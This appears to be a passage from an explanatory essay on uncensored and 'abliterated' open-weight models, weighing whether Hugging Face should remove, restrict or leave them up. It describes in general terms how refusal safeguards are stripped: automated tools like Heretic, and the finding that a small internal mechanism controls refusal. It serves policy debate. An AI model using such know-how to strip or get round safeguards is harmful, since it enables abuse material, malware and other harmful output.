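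The UK government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, included an offence covering AI models made or adapted to generate sexual abuse images of children. The government later proposed letting authorised organisations, such as child-protection charities and AI developers, test models for this ability. The proposal addresses testers' legal risk, but a hobbyist working alone would be unlikely to get authorisation.

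### Remove, restrict or leave up?

Removing uncensored models would make them harder to find, probably most of all for casual users. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that Hugging Face is "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepted that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but saw a real difference between that and offering the finished models to everyone.

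Deleting altered models probably makes the most difference for the largest ones. Automated tools can alter a small model on a home computer in minutes, so a moderately skilled user can easily replace a deleted version. Few people have the hardware at home to alter or run a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, but a criminal could rent a server to do both, and downloading an already altered version would save some of the work.

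Takedowns also have limited reach because other people's copies stay online. Weidmann, Heretic's developer, told NPR he was working to keep the tool available in case platforms remove abliterated models. If those models move to sites with weaker malware checks, the people who download them will be less safe.

Researchers would also lose material. Most counts of uncensored models come from public pages on Hugging Face, and Han and Takahashi could test their safety patch on real altered models because those models were available to download. When a model is removed, its discussion threads can disappear with it, including any reports of its flaws. Hugging Face could reduce this loss by archiving removed models for approved researchers, although independent hobbyists would again struggle to get access.

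Restricting access is a milder choice. The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment commissioned by the British government and cited by Michigan Public, says platforms can limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes. But an "I accept" button stops hardly anyone. A serious restriction would require someone to check who is applying and why, and an uploader who wants as many downloads as possible is a poor choice for that job.

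Stricter checks would favour people with a university or company address. A hobbyist who tests models under a pseudonym might be turned away, even if their work is good. Some would get an unrestricted copy, as people did with Llama 3, and might then be reluctant to report a flaw in a model they weren't supposed to have. According to the report, it can also be difficult to tell legitimate uses from malicious ones once weights are public.

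Hugging Face could instead ask the few accounts that publish most of the compressed copies to stop converting models sold as attack tools. Banning those accounts would be a mistake, because they also convert thousands of ordinary models that hobbyists use and test. The original versions of the attack tools would stay up, so researchers could still study them, and anyone with some technical skill could make a compressed copy. This would slow the spread of such models more than it would slow research, at least until somebody else took over the conversions.

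Leaving everything up is easiest for researchers and cheapest for Hugging Face, but it lets people who want to misuse a model get it as easily as people who want to study it. The company's policy also has little effect if pages that plainly break it stay online. Making models available doesn't by itself produce flaw reports. Hugging Face could ask uploaders to record what they changed and tested, which would take honest uploaders a few minutes and make their models more useful as evidence.

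### The argument over a middle course

Weidmann thinks removing safeguards merely turns a model into "an answering machine". According to 何, he also says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. He may be right that most users are harmless, but research seems unlikely to be the main reason, since so much of the demand comes from roleplay. Download counts don't show what people use the models for.

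Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, takes the opposite view. She told Transformer that the potential benefits of these models don't outweigh the risks, and that whoever releases one loses control of it. That loss of control also counts against releasing ordinary open-weight models, but their benefits are probably larger because far more people use them. George Kurtz called abliterated models "certainly problematic", though he runs CrowdStrike, a security company that sells protection against the attacks he is worried about.

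Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research made abliteration possible, said he felt "a bit torn". He doesn't want developers to have complete control over what a model will do, but he doesn't want models with almost no limits either. He called for research into ways to customise a model without removing all its safeguards.

In *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026), Multiverse Computing announced versions of two Chinese models that it says answer questions on censored topics but still refuse harmful requests. Hobbyists could check this claim by giving the original and altered versions the same prompts, some about Chinese politics and some asking for harmful material such as malware. If the company is right, only the answers to the political prompts should change much.

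Multiverse also calls these models "uncensored", so if Hugging Face deleted models by searching for that word, it would remove these along with the ones built for attacks.

Models that drop only some kinds of refusal may generally be difficult to make. Arditi and his colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. If political and harmful requests trigger the same mechanism, weakening it will affect both. Anyone determined to strip the remaining safeguards from a partly altered model can also do so. Partly altered models could still reduce demand for models with no safeguards, because many people who download those want to get past only one or two kinds of refusal.
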